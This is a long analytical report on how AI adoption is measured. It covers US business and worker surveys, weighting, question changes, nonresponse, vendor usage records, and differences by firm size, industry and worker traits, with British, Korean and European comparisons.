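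Free tools still fail to reach some people. Farmer.Chat needs mobile data, and one Kenyan woman complained that trainers had promised she could use it free. Among the Kenyan users surveyed, 51% had a university or polytechnic education and only 28% were women. How people hear about the app may explain part of the gender gap. Training sessions had introduced 42% of the women to it, against 15% of the men, while men were much more likely to have found it on social media. The app reaches a more balanced group in India, where women make up roughly 45% of users according to the Rockefeller Foundation, which funds the app's developer, Digital Green.

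### How much use runs through specialised tools

Professionals have access to more of these routes than farmers do, but they still use general assistants more than specialised tools. Thomson Reuters' *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) surveyed 1,514 people in law, tax, accounting, corporate risk and government across 27 countries in October and November 2025. For their work, 57% used public tools such as ChatGPT, 44% used business assistants such as Microsoft Copilot, and 31% used paid tools built for their industry. Many used more than one kind. Among people at law firms, the shares were closer together, at 55%, 38% and 35%, according to Black's *AI in the legal profession* (2026). Black describes these figures as shares of firms, although the survey counted individuals.

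Thomson Reuters sells specialised tools, including CoCounsel, an assistant for lawyers and accountants. In its *Future of Professionals Report 2026*, the company argues that general assistants are "not sufficient" for work where mistakes carry serious consequences. It drew respondents from its own lists and screened them for familiarity with AI, which probably raised all three figures, especially the one for specialised tools. The lead of general assistants is more believable because these biases favour the kind of product the company sells.

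Specialised tools are catching up, with their share rising by 14 points in a year. Another 42% of respondents were planning or considering them, while a quarter had no plans to use public tools. Plans do not reliably predict use, though. In the previous year's survey, 29% expected generative AI to be central to their work within a year, but the share who said it was central rose by only three points.

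The survey also suggests that general assistants got ahead because individuals could start using ChatGPT while their employers were still deciding what to buy. Only 40% of respondents said their organisation used generative AI, so at least 17% were using a public tool at an organisation that, as far as they knew, had not adopted the technology. Some of them presumably had permission.

British small firms lean even more heavily on general assistants. Of the 363 AI users in the study by Bharier and colleagues, 298 used only generic tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, and 65 had "bespoke" tools tailored to the organisation. Some specialised tools fit neither category. A dentist who subscribes to a standard AI product for dentists, for example, could reasonably have given either answer.

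None of these figures measures depth of use. *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026) reports that 74% of professionals in a later Thomson Reuters survey were using AI several times a week by spring 2026, but that figure does not show which tools they were using. Vendors' logs would show how heavily people use each tool, but each vendor can see only its own customers.

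## How surveys count AI users, and why the counts differ

National figures for AI use come mostly from surveys, and their results differ. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three careful American surveys that gave rates of 18%, 41% and 78% for the end of 2025. The 18% is the share of firms that use AI, from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The 41% is the share of workers who use generative AI in their jobs, from the Real-Time Population Survey, which a group of economists has run online since 2020. The 78% is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, whether or not they use it themselves, as reported by executives in the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty.

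Surveys disagree about the number of AI users partly because they count different things. If 20 of a firm's 100 workers use ChatGPT for work, that adds one firm to the BTOS count, 20 workers to the Real-Time Population Survey's and 100 workers to the Atlanta Fed's. A good deal of the disagreement has other causes.

### Whom each survey asks

Every year the Census Bureau picks about 1.2 million businesses for its Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) and divides them into six panels (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, 2026). The panels take turns, each receiving the questionnaire every 12 weeks for a year, so about 200,000 businesses receive it every two weeks. Someone at the business reports whether it used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to in the next six months. Replying is voluntary, and the Census Bureau estimates that the form takes about nine minutes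 (*Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release*, 2026). The sample leaves out farms, government bodies and businesses without employees, so it does not cover the sole traders who appear in British surveys.

The Real-Time Population Survey goes to individuals. For each quarterly round, the survey company Qualtrics supplies about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 from an online panel of some 15 million people, according to *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026). Participants earn roughly $1.65 to $2.75. They read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and then answer the question "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", which doesn't specify a time period. People join the panel by choice, so the survey has no response rate comparable to that of BTOS.

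The researchers make these volunteers resemble the country with a method called raking. They adjust each person's weight until the sample matches the government's main labour survey on one trait, such as age, then do the same for education, income, region and other traits, and repeat the cycle until all the traits match at once. The weighted answers also come close to government figures on things the researchers had not tried to match, including earnings, job tenure and working from home. People who take online surveys for money might still be keener on technology than other people. The best evidence against this bias is that the survey's figure for ChatGPT use agreed with one from a survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. However, that comparison dates from 2024 and reveals little about use at work.

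The Atlanta Fed's survey is much smaller. In November 2025, 1,032 executives reported which of seven kinds of technology their firms used: autonomous vehicles, robotics, machine learning for data, machine learning for images, text generation with large language models, creation of visual content, and "other". By April 2026 the Atlanta Fed had asked these questions only once, so the 78% can't show whether use is rising or falling.

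| | BTOS | Real-Time Population Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Someone at the business | An adult aged 18 to 64 | A senior executive |
| What counts as AI | Any AI | Generative AI | Any of seven technologies |
| Period | Last two weeks | No set period | Current use |
| Responses | About 20,000 every two weeks | About 5,000 a quarter | 1,032 |
| What the rate measures | Firms that use AI | Workers who use it | Workers whose firm uses it |
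| End of 2025 | 18% | 41% | 78% |
| Newest figure | 25.0% (late October 2026) | 40.5% (August 2026) | 78% (November 2025) |

The newest BTOS figure comes from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the Census results kept by the consultant Kent Applied. The newest figure for workers comes from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

### What weighting changes

A firm-weighted rate counts every firm once, whatever its size. An employment-weighted rate counts each firm in proportion to its staff. The two differ a lot in the United States, where firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but provide only 26.6% of jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that 17% of these small firms use AI and 37% of the larger ones do. Then

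firm-weighted rate = 0.95 × 17% + 0.05 × 37% = 18%

employment-weighted rate = 0.266 × 17% + 0.734 × 37% ≈ 32%

The two adoption rates are invented, but the results, 18% and 32%, match those Bonney and colleagues calculated from the BTOS answers for November 2025 to January 2026.

Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between 18% and 78%. Allen considered differences in samples and in the unit counted the most important reason the surveys disagree, but this seems too strong for the two surveys of firms. Firms with at least 250 employees provide 56.2% of jobs. Even if they all used AI, about half of the remaining workers would also have to be at AI-using firms for the total to reach 78%. The share in BTOS is far lower among smaller firms, and only 37% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in the spring of 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large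 Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

Some published rates are neither firm-weighted nor employment-weighted. The unweighted average in the Atlanta Fed's survey is 69.4%, but 27.4% of the firms that replied had at least 250 employees, compared with 0.9% of American firms. The figure therefore describes only the sample. The *AI Survey Appendix* for the CFO Survey, which questions finance chiefs, likewise states that the survey's unweighted results apply to the average firm in the sample. For national figures, the researchers match the sample to Census data on sector and size, then weight each firm by its share of employment.

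### Definitions, time limits and what respondents know

Part of the remaining gap comes from the Atlanta Fed's list of technologies. Because the list includes robots, a factory with robots on its production line counts as an AI user even if nobody there has used a chatbot. Counting only text generation with large language models lowers the figure from 78% to 54%.

That is still far above 32%. The Census Bureau designed the BTOS questions to capture significant use, and Allen suspects that regular respondents still read them that way. A manager who knows that two colleagues occasionally use ChatGPT might reasonably answer no to the Census Bureau but yes to the Atlanta Fed, which asks whether the firm uses text generation at all.

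The period a survey asks about also matters, most visibly in surveys of workers. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, 40.7% used generative AI for their jobs, 35.2% had used it at least once in the previous week and 12% used it daily. Gallup found that 50% of the 23,717 employees it surveyed in February 2026 used AI, with 28% using it at least a few times a week and 13% daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce as daily adoption hits* (2026). Gallup's 50% includes people who had used AI only a few times in the past year, as *AI at Work, Quantified* explains. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) put use among workers in the mid-to-high 30% range at the end of 2025. The overall rates range from the mid-30s to 50%, but the two daily rates differ by only about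 one percentage point. Most people probably find it easier to say whether they use something every day than whether they "use" it at all.

Respondents also differ in what they know. In BTOS, 10% to 11% answer "do not know" to the question about AI. The Census Bureau keeps them in the total when it calculates percentages, which lowers the published rate. If these firms use AI as often as the others, the 18% should be about 20%. If all of them use it, the rate would be between 28% and 29%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) argues for asking executives because they should know more. But executives may miss shadow AI, as the technology managers in the DSIT survey may have.

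This could explain an oddity in the figures for generative AI. The Atlanta Fed's survey found that 54% of workers are at firms that use large language models, and the Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers use generative AI. If all of those users worked at the adopting firms, they would make up three-quarters of the staff there. In the DSIT survey, British adopters reported that an average of only 30% of their staff used it. The comparison is rough because the countries and dates differ, but it suggests that many workers use generative AI at firms whose executives don't count it. Allen thinks unapproved use is unlikely to be a major cause of the differences now, because executives already report such high rates of AI use. But those rates cover AI of every kind, and the 54% figure for large language models leaves plenty of room for unapproved use at other firms.

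### How a new question raised the rate

Until the autumn of 2025, the BTOS asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services", wording the Census Bureau meant to exclude simple tasks such as drafting emails. On November 17, 2025, the bureau began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions", which includes marketing, accounts and personnel. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, compared the results before and after the change and found a rate of 10% in September and 17.3% in November.

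The change affected some industries far more than others. In Allen's figures, the rate rose by 10.6 points in professional services and 7.5 points in manufacturing, but professional services started much higher, so the relative increases were 47% and 159%. Law firms and consultancies sell documents and advice, so their staff may already have counted writing with AI as producing a service. A factory that used AI only to write job advertisements would have answered no in September and yes in November.

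Joining the two series would therefore show AI use growing by more than 70% in about two months, although most of that jump came from the change in wording. The Census Bureau did not run the two wordings side by side, so nobody can calculate a reliable conversion factor. A government shutdown also stopped the survey from October 1 to November 13, leaving weeks between the last answers to the old question and the first to the new one. No single factor would work for every industry, because it would need to be about 1.5 for professional services and 2.6 for manufacturing. Growth within each series is still meaningful. The rate of AI use rose by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old wording, and from 17.3% to 24.6% between early November 2025 and early October 2026 under the new one.

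*Firms using AI*, by Poleg, and *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, by Willison (2026), both chart the two wordings as separate lines. Willison revisits a September 2025 chart from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, which showed AI use at firms with at least 250 employees falling from about 14% in July to about 12% by August. Under the broader question, the same group reported about 30% in February 2026 and 40.7% in October. These later figures do not prove that the dip was false, because the old question was dropped before anyone could see whether the decline would continue. But the dip was only two points in one size group, on a question that left out most office work, so it was weak evidence of a general slowdown.

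The Census Bureau changed the question again on October 19, 2026. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of September 29, had led federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". BTOS respondents now report whether their business used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that the government formerly called it AI. The examples in the question, which used to be technical terms such as machine learning and natural language processing, are now tasks such as forecasting, pricing, marketing and quality control.

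These two changes could push the answers in opposite directions. Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so few shopkeepers would say they use it. Familiar tasks might remind them of software they do use. The national rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the changes and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two. These figures are close to the earlier trend, a rise of about 0.3 points per survey. The effect may be small, or two larger effects may have cancelled out. In health care and social assistance the rate fell from 27.6% to 24.6%, but it had jumped by almost three points just before, so the fall could be noise.

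### Whether the answers hold up later

BTOS also covers expected use, so researchers can compare businesses' forecasts with their actual use six months later. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper by Highfill and Samuels, does this for 2023 to 2026. Businesses at first adopted AI more slowly than they had expected, then briefly faster, and recently at about the expected rate. In the third quarter of 2023, they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, TechInformed reported. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20% expected to use AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026, just over 21% did.

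Goldschlag found another sign that firms' forecasts help predict AI use. The share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, about six months before growth in actual use sped up.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* reports that the average forecast was within 2 percentage points of actual use over the whole period. But the actual rate was only 4.6% at the beginning of 2024, so a 2-point error then would have been almost half of it. Accuracy also varied widely by industry, and professional services and finance still underestimated growth in their own AI use at the end of 2025. Forecasts made in the six months before the November rewording can't be properly compared with actual use, because the survey measured actual use with a different question.

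The check is also limited because it compares survey answers with later survey answers. A firm that does not realise its accounting software contains AI will expect not to use AI and will report six months later that it doesn't, so its answers will match even though both are wrong. National totals can also match the forecast when individual firms were mistaken, as long as the number of firms that dropped their plans roughly equals the number that adopted AI unexpectedly.

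Highfill and Samuels also compared the reasons for adopting AI that early adopters gave for 2016 to 2018 with later output and productivity by industry, to see whether the outcomes matched. Productivity grew relatively faster where firms had mainly wanted to expand their goods or services. Labour's contribution to growth did not fall significantly where firms had wanted to automate labour. The data covered whole industries, including many firms that never adopted AI, so a real effect could easily have been too diluted to show up in the average.

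The survey of workers has recently become harder to interpret. Its rate rose from 40.7% in November 2025 to 43.4% in February and 45.2% in May 2026, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026), a table from the Federal Reserve's public database. By August it had fallen to 40.5%. Each round has roughly 3,500 employed respondents, so chance alone would rarely produce a drop of nearly five points. A summer lull is also unlikely, since the rate did not dip in August 2025. Meanwhile, the BTOS rate for firms rose from 20.6% in late May to 23.2% in late August. Some workers may have stopped using AI for work, or the August panel may have differed from the earlier ones in a way that the weights did not correct. The November results should help show which.

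The choice of survey can change what economists conclude about growth. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Utilization and Economic Performance*, compared AI use with output after 2020. Where more workers reported using AI, output in that industry and state had tended to grow faster. The pattern did not appear when they used BTOS rates instead. BTOS gave them one rate per industry, while the worker data also varied by state, so the difference may come from the level of detail as much as from who answered the survey. Makridis, Highfill and Samuels say their results do not show cause and effect.

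### People who don't reply and people who exaggerate

About 117,000 businesses answered the AI supplement, a longer set of questions that the Census Bureau added to BTOS from November 2025 to February 2026. Bonney and colleagues report a response rate of about 10%. The large number of replies keeps random error small, but it doesn't correct for differences between the firms that replied and the 90% that didn't. If 18% of the firms that replied use AI but only 9% of the rest do, the true rate would be just under 10%. If 27% of the rest do, it would be about 26%.

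The direction of any such bias is unclear. After the first round, the Census Bureau contacts firms only by email and they answer online, which may favour businesses comfortable with computers. But firms busy installing new systems may have less time to respond.

The Census Bureau corrects for differences in response by state, sector and size, but it uses only three size classes: up to 4 employees, 5 to 19, and 20 or more. A business with 25 employees is in the same class as one with 2,500. Firms with at least 50 employees make up about 10% of BTOS replies but only 5% of American firms. At the illustrative rates used earlier, this overrepresentation would raise the national figure by about a percentage point if the weights did not correct it at all. That is a minor problem compared with the possibility that AI users are more, or less, willing to reply than other firms. The Census Bureau acknowledges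 that it has no direct measure of such errors.

The Census Bureau did test whether people understood the questions in the supplement. Its *Generic Information Collection Request* set out a plan for up to 30 interviews in which staff would ask respondents how they arrived at their answers as they worked through the form. The interviews ended in June 2025, and the bureau then split a confusing question about technologies into two, one on AI techniques and one on business functions, according to its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025). But the plan gave priority to firms that had already reported using AI, and interviewing those firms is a poor way to find people who use AI without knowing it.

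Respondents may also shade their answers to look good. Allen suggests that the pressure has changed direction. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, many companies worried about security, so staff had a reason not to admit using it. More recently, senior leaders may feel that they ought to be using AI to save money, which would raise reported use in surveys of executives in particular. Nobody has measured how large this effect is. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expect bigger productivity gains from AI than their workers do, but this could as easily reflect honest optimism as pressure. The same executives also reported using AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, which seems low if they were exaggerating to look good.

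Companies that sell AI raise the rate in a simpler way, by choosing whom to survey. The Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026), which also draws on records from the workplace AI company Glean, found that 87% of "digital workers" used AI at work. It surveyed 6,000 full-time digital workers in the United States, Britain and Australia, presumably few of them cooks or bus drivers. If digital workers made up half of the workforce and nobody else used AI, 87% of them would be about 44% of all workers, close to the Real-Time Population Survey's figure. The 87% may be accurate for the people surveyed, but it would be misleading as a national rate.

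*Study: Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* (2026), published by Trade and Industry Development in June, reports a survey by the US Chamber of Commerce Foundation and the polling company Ipsos that found half of all workers at small businesses use AI at work. In BTOS, only 21% to 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees were using AI even by October. Both findings could be roughly right if many of these workers use AI without their firm counting it, or if the Foundation's small businesses include fairly large ones. But the share of workers who use AI is a misleading measure of how many small firms have adopted it, and headlines often confuse the two.

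### What the surveys miss about specialised tools

All these surveys are poorly suited to counting specialised tools. The Real-Time Population Survey gives ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as its examples, none of which is specific to a profession. A doctor who uses an AI scribe every day might not put it in the same category. A dentist whose X-ray software highlights possible cavities uses AI, but it may not be generative, and the dentist may think of it only as X-ray software. Both are likely to answer "no" rather than "do not know", so the 10% to 11% of "do not know" answers in BTOS is a poor guide to how many firms use AI without realising it. The undercount is probably largest at firms that got AI as an add-on from their accounting or record-keeping supplier, because nobody there had to decide to adopt it.

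Even when respondents know that they use AI, the national surveys seldom record which product they use. The BTOS supplement covers 15 business functions, and Bonney and colleagues found that adopters most often used AI for sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and information technology (41%). A firm that uses AI for sales and marketing might be paying for a specialised marketing tool or asking ChatGPT for slogans. Researchers can ask about specific products when they survey a single profession, as Bagla and colleagues did at one Atlanta hospital and Thomson Reuters did for law and accounting, but these surveys are small or come from companies with a commercial interest.

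### What usage records can and can't show

Usage records are counts from a product's own logs, customer lists or payments. They avoid faulty memory and wishful answers, and they can show depth of use in a way that surveys can't. Abridge's logs, for example, showed how often doctors kept the drafted note.

Logs of general assistants are harder to interpret, because the vendor sees the conversation but usually doesn't know the user's job. Bick and colleagues compared their survey with published records from ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. In the survey, they identified each worker's occupation and showed the worker its ten most important tasks from a government list. The worker marked the tasks that were part of their job, and then the ones that generative AI regularly helped with. For the chat records, a program assigned each conversation to a task on the same list.

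Correlations between every pair of the four sources were below 0.4, so the chat records differed from one another as well as from the survey. The main reason seems to be that the program assigns chats to vague tasks. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers have jobs that officially include that task. A lawyer polishing a contract is drafting a legal document, and a scientist polishing a paper is writing up research, but in the chat both look like editing. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the chat records but only 22% in the survey. Several economists have used chat records to estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, and Bick and colleagues think those estimates are probably inaccurate.

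The survey can miss some AI use because it shows workers only ten tasks, and they may use AI for others. Chat records have a larger gap because they cover only people who use the product. They can't produce an adoption rate without a separate count of the people who might have used it.

Specialised tools largely avoid the problem of vague tasks. An AI scribe's vendor knows that the user is a clinician and the task is a medical note, and the hospital knows how many clinicians it employs. This is why the best evidence on depth of use comes from places like the network that Aslim and colleagues studied. But the logs from these places cover only one product at one employer, so a doctor who replaces the scribe with ChatGPT looks the same in them as one who goes back to typing.

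Customer lists and payment records have wider coverage but give less detail. Abridge's list of more than 300 health systems, for example, does not show how many of their doctors use its tool. Payment records leave out people on free accounts and, unless they cover personal spending, workers who pay with their own cards. When a supplier adds an AI feature to software the customer already had, the records don't show it separately from the rest of the subscription.

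National spending statistics could fill some of these gaps, but the Census Bureau planned to drop software from the details of capital spending in its Annual Integrated Economic Survey from survey year 2025, to save businesses time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* urged it to keep the software question and add a separate one on AI spending. Without the separate question, even a complete software total would not show how much was spent on AI.

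## Which firms and which workers use AI

A business's size and industry are closely related to whether it uses AI. Bonney and colleagues give the most detailed American account, based on the roughly 117,000 replies to the BTOS supplement.

### Size, industry and age

Bonney and colleagues describe the relationship between size and AI use as J-shaped. Firms with at least 250 employees are the most likely to use AI, but the very smallest firms are slightly ahead of those a little bigger. Newer BTOS results have the same shape. Willison averaged them over the six surveys ending on October 4, 2026:

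| Employees | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

The smallest firms' lead is only about two points, but it is odd that they have one at all, because bigger firms have an arithmetical advantage. Suppose that a firm counted as a user if anyone in it used AI, and that each employee had the same chance q of doing so, independently of the others. A firm with n employees would then be a user with probability

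1 − (1 − q)^n

If each worker independently had the same chance of adopting AI, that chance would have to be about 12% for a two-person firm to reach an adoption rate of 23.3%. A firm of 15 would then reach 86%, but the actual rate for firms of 10 to 19 is 22.1%.

One reason for the mismatch is that colleagues do similar work and tend to take up AI together or not at all. Another is probably that respondents at larger firms don't report all of their colleagues' AI use. In a two-person firm, the person who fills in the form may well be the AI user, but in a firm of 15, the manager may not know that the bookkeeper uses ChatGPT, or may not count it as use by the business. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so at least 5% of firms had workers using AI without counting as users themselves. The smallest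 firms' lead may therefore come partly from the way the survey works. It may also be real, since an owner with two employees can start using a tool without consulting anyone.

According to the Census Bureau, AI use rose between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Fewer than 20% of firms with up to four employees were using it.

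Industry matters at least as much as firm size. In early May 2026, 39.7% of firms in the information sector (which includes publishing, software and telecommunications) and 33.9% in finance and insurance used AI, compared with about 14% in retail and 19.8% nationally. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, Bonney and colleagues put the rate at 50% to 60%. (The numbers 51, 52 and 54 beside these sectors' names on their poster are industry codes, not adoption rates.) Retailers did not expect to catch up soon, as about 17% expected to be using AI within six months, compared with about 42% of information firms.

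A firm's age may matter too. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found higher AI use at younger and more productive firms. JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* counts a small business as an adopter once it has paid for an AI service. It reports that 10% of businesses founded in 2025 had done so within six months, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years to reach the same share.

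The bank's comparison does not separate the effect of a firm's age from that of the calendar year. Businesses founded in 2019 had few AI services to buy in their first years and reached 10% six years later, in 2025, at about the same date as the newer firms. The newer firms' result is still notable, because they had only a few months to make a first payment while the older ones had several years. But the figures are weak evidence that new firms adopt AI twelve times as fast.

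### The British figures

The British government's second survey of businesses, *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026), covered 3,503 businesses by phone between January and April 2026 and included 50 longer follow-up interviews. *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026) reports that AI use doubled in a year, from 16% of businesses to 32%. Real estate had the second-highest rate of any sector, at 45%. Estate agents write many property descriptions and emails, which may help explain the high rate.

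In a separate British business survey by the ONS, the national statistics office, 28% of firms with fewer than ten staff and 49% of those with at least 250 were using AI. The largest firms were thus about 1.75 times as likely as the smallest to use it. The ratio is almost identical in Willison's American averages, although the smallest firms there are those with one to four employees.

Bharier and colleagues report much higher AI use among small and medium-sized British firms. More than half of those the British Chambers of Commerce surveyed in early 2026 used AI, up from around a third in 2025. The government's 32% is the better guide to British business as a whole, because its researchers set out to interview a representative sample, while firms that answer a business association's survey may be better connected and more interested in AI than most. The two surveys still agree fairly well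 on growth, with rises of roughly 16 to 20 points in a year.

### How far AI reaches inside a firm

Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of American firms using AI used it in three or fewer of 15 business functions, and that they used it least in distribution, production and sourcing. At firms where workers used generative AI, the most common task was writing or editing (85%), followed by searching for information or technical help (50%) and analysing documents (47%). Only 13% reported coding, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. About 65% used it for three tasks or fewer.

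General assistants handle all of the most common tasks well, so a firm that uses AI to edit its emails has little need for a specialised tool. The supplement does not identify products, but its answers fit the finding that most professional use of AI is through general assistants.

Tabarrok reports that 64% of firms adopting AI changed nothing about the business to use it, 15% trained existing staff, 15% built new workflows and just over 1% hired anyone with AI skills. This is close to what Bresnahan and Greenstein's work on computers would suggest for the early stage of adoption, when firms have the technology but have not yet done much co-invention, meaning working out how to make it useful in their own business.

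Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of users used AI only to assist with tasks, and that 91% used it to assist, including those who also used it to replace tasks or create new ones. Tabarrok's figures from the same supplement differ. Of all AI-using firms, 44% said that AI had supplemented an employee's existing work, 10% that it had performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% that it had introduced a new task. The two sets of figures are consistent if the 66% and 91% cover only firms that reported some effect on tasks. In that case, about half of all adopters would have reported no such effect, and the share using AI only to assist would be closer to a third.

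Few firms have replaced employees' tasks with AI, but replacement is becoming more extensive where it happens. Among those that had, the share saying AI had taken over "a large number" of tasks rose from 2.4% in the winter of 2023–24 to 7.1% two years later, and the share saying "a moderate number" rose from 13% to 22%. The other 71% said a small number. Adopters made up 18% of firms, and only a tenth of them had replaced any tasks, so AI had taken over a large number of tasks at roughly one American firm in 800.

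The reported effects on jobs are also small. In the latest supplement, 2.0% of firms said that AI had reduced their total employment in the previous six months, 2.3% said it had increased it and 95.7% reported no change. These must be shares of AI users, not of all firms, because in the earlier round 5.4% reported an increase or decrease when only about 5% of firms used AI. About 0.4% of all firms had therefore reported job cuts caused by AI. According to Tabarrok, weighting the answers by employment made little difference.

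These figures cover only six months, which limits what they can show. A firm that stops replacing people who leave may not think of that as AI reducing employment. The figures also count firms rather than jobs, so a cut of 2,000 jobs at one company counts the same as a cut of one job at another.

### Does broader use go with better results?

Bonney and colleagues also ran regressions, which estimate how an outcome varies with one factor while holding other measured factors constant. Firms that used AI in more functions and tasks, and invested more in adapting their operations to it, tended to report better commercial performance. Firms that used AI in more functions and invested more in adapting their operations were also more likely to report that AI had reduced their employment. Individual workers' use of AI had no significant link with job cuts once the regressions accounted for those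 two factors.

The data cannot establish that building AI into a business improves its results or lets it shed staff. A firm with rising sales can afford software and training, so good performance may lead to broad AI use rather than result from it. A firm already planning to cut back-office staff may buy AI to cover the gap, and its managers may then credit AI with the cuts. The same person usually reports both the firm's AI use and its performance, and an optimistic manager may exaggerate both. The link with job cuts also rests on few cases. If about 18% of 117,000 respondents used AI and 2% of those reported cuts, roughly 400 firms reported cuts.

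The British small firms show a similar pattern. Roughly one in five of those with bespoke AI systems (about 13 of 65) told Bharier and colleagues that AI had directly led to staff reductions, against 3% of those using only generic tools (about 9 of 298). The difference is too large to be chance, but firms do not commission bespoke systems at random. A firm that does so probably already has a costly process in mind, and may have staff reductions in mind too. Both studies make it fairly plausible that giving staff a chatbot does not by itself lead firms to cut jobs. There is stronger evidence on whether small adopters end up doing better.

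### What payments and product logs show

The best-known series based on payment records shows much higher AI adoption than BTOS, even though payment records miss free accounts and so should produce lower figures than surveys. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of American businesses paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, while the BTOS rate was under 25%. The gap is presumably due to which businesses the series covers. It appears to come from Ramp, which provides business cards and expense software, and firms that manage their spending through a financial technology company are likely to buy other new software as well.

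To see which firms bought ChatGPT Enterprise, Chatterji and colleagues matched its accounts to the financial reports of American public companies. They compared 417 adopters with 11,784 non-adopters. The adopters were larger and more valuable. Relative to their size, they also spent more on research and development, and on the accounting category that covers sales, marketing and administration. Economists often use spending in that category as a rough measure of investment in a firm's organisation.

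These numbers don't give an adoption rate, because the researchers included only a random sample of adopters to avoid revealing how many customers OpenAI has. They studied only one product, and OpenAI, which sells it, employed or paid all of them. A company they classed as a non-adopter might have bought Claude or Gemini for its whole staff. If such companies tend to be large and research-heavy, the true differences between AI users and non-users are bigger than those the researchers found. On the other hand, the product is aimed at large organisations, and the researchers excluded public companies that had bought only OpenAI's other plans, such as ChatGPT Business. Some of the size difference may therefore reflect which plan a company chose rather than whether it used AI.

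To see who used the product inside these firms, the researchers looked at more than 17 million messages from 1,764 organisations with job-title data, six months after each had adopted it. Use was spread across departments and ranks, but early-career workers sent many more messages than senior ones, and marketing and communications staff sent more than executives. The most common uses were writing, communication and pulling together information, as in the Census Bureau's supplement.

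A message count is a crude measure of depth of use. Junior staff do more first drafts, and a beginner may need ten messages to get what an experienced colleague gets in two. Senior staff may also benefit from AI without sending any messages, for example when a junior analyst uses it to prepare their briefing. The finding still fits survey evidence on workers' age.

### Differences among workers

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers online in May and June 2025. They found that 51.8% had used generative AI for work at some point and 37.4% had in the previous week. Use was higher among younger, better-educated and better-paid workers, and much higher in professional, managerial and office jobs than in sales, service or manual ones.

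These traits overlap, since well-paid people tend to have degrees and office jobs. Suh and Oh therefore estimated how much each was associated with use when the others, along with industry and firm size, stayed the same:

| Comparison | Difference in the probability of using generative AI |
|---|---|
| Aged 20–29 rather than 50–59 | +32 points |
| Aged 30–39 rather than 50–59 | +23 points |
| Aged 40–49 rather than 50–59 | +14 points |
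| Four-year degree rather than high school | +13 points |
| Master's degree rather than high school | +18 points |
| Doctorate rather than high school | +33 points |
| Man rather than woman | +7 points |
| Ten more working hours a week | +2 points |
| Higher income | No significant difference |

Better-paid Koreans use AI more, but apparently because of their occupations, education and other traits rather than their pay itself. Two people with the same job and schooling but different pay are about equally likely to use it. A low-paid worker whose job offers little use for AI is still at a disadvantage. The survey used an online panel, which probably under-represents people who dislike computers, so the gaps by age and education could be wider in the whole workforce.

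European data avoid that problem but are older. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) uses the European Working Conditions Survey, for which interviewers visited about 36,600 workers in 35 countries, mostly in the first half of 2024. Of these workers, 12% used generative AI for their jobs, and national rates ranged from under 3% to about a quarter. These levels are well out of date, since other estimates suggest that three in ten European workers may have used AI tools by 2025, but the pattern of who adopts first is more durable.

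Henseke scored each occupation's exposure by how many of its tasks generative AI could help with, so accountants score high and roofers low. Exposure strongly predicted use, especially among workers with a degree, those whose own work involved a lot of analysis and problem-solving, and employees with a say in workplace decisions. Workplace size made no such difference, in contrast to the surveys of firms. Workers can open a free account without a large employer's help, and in early 2024 few employers were supplying AI tools.

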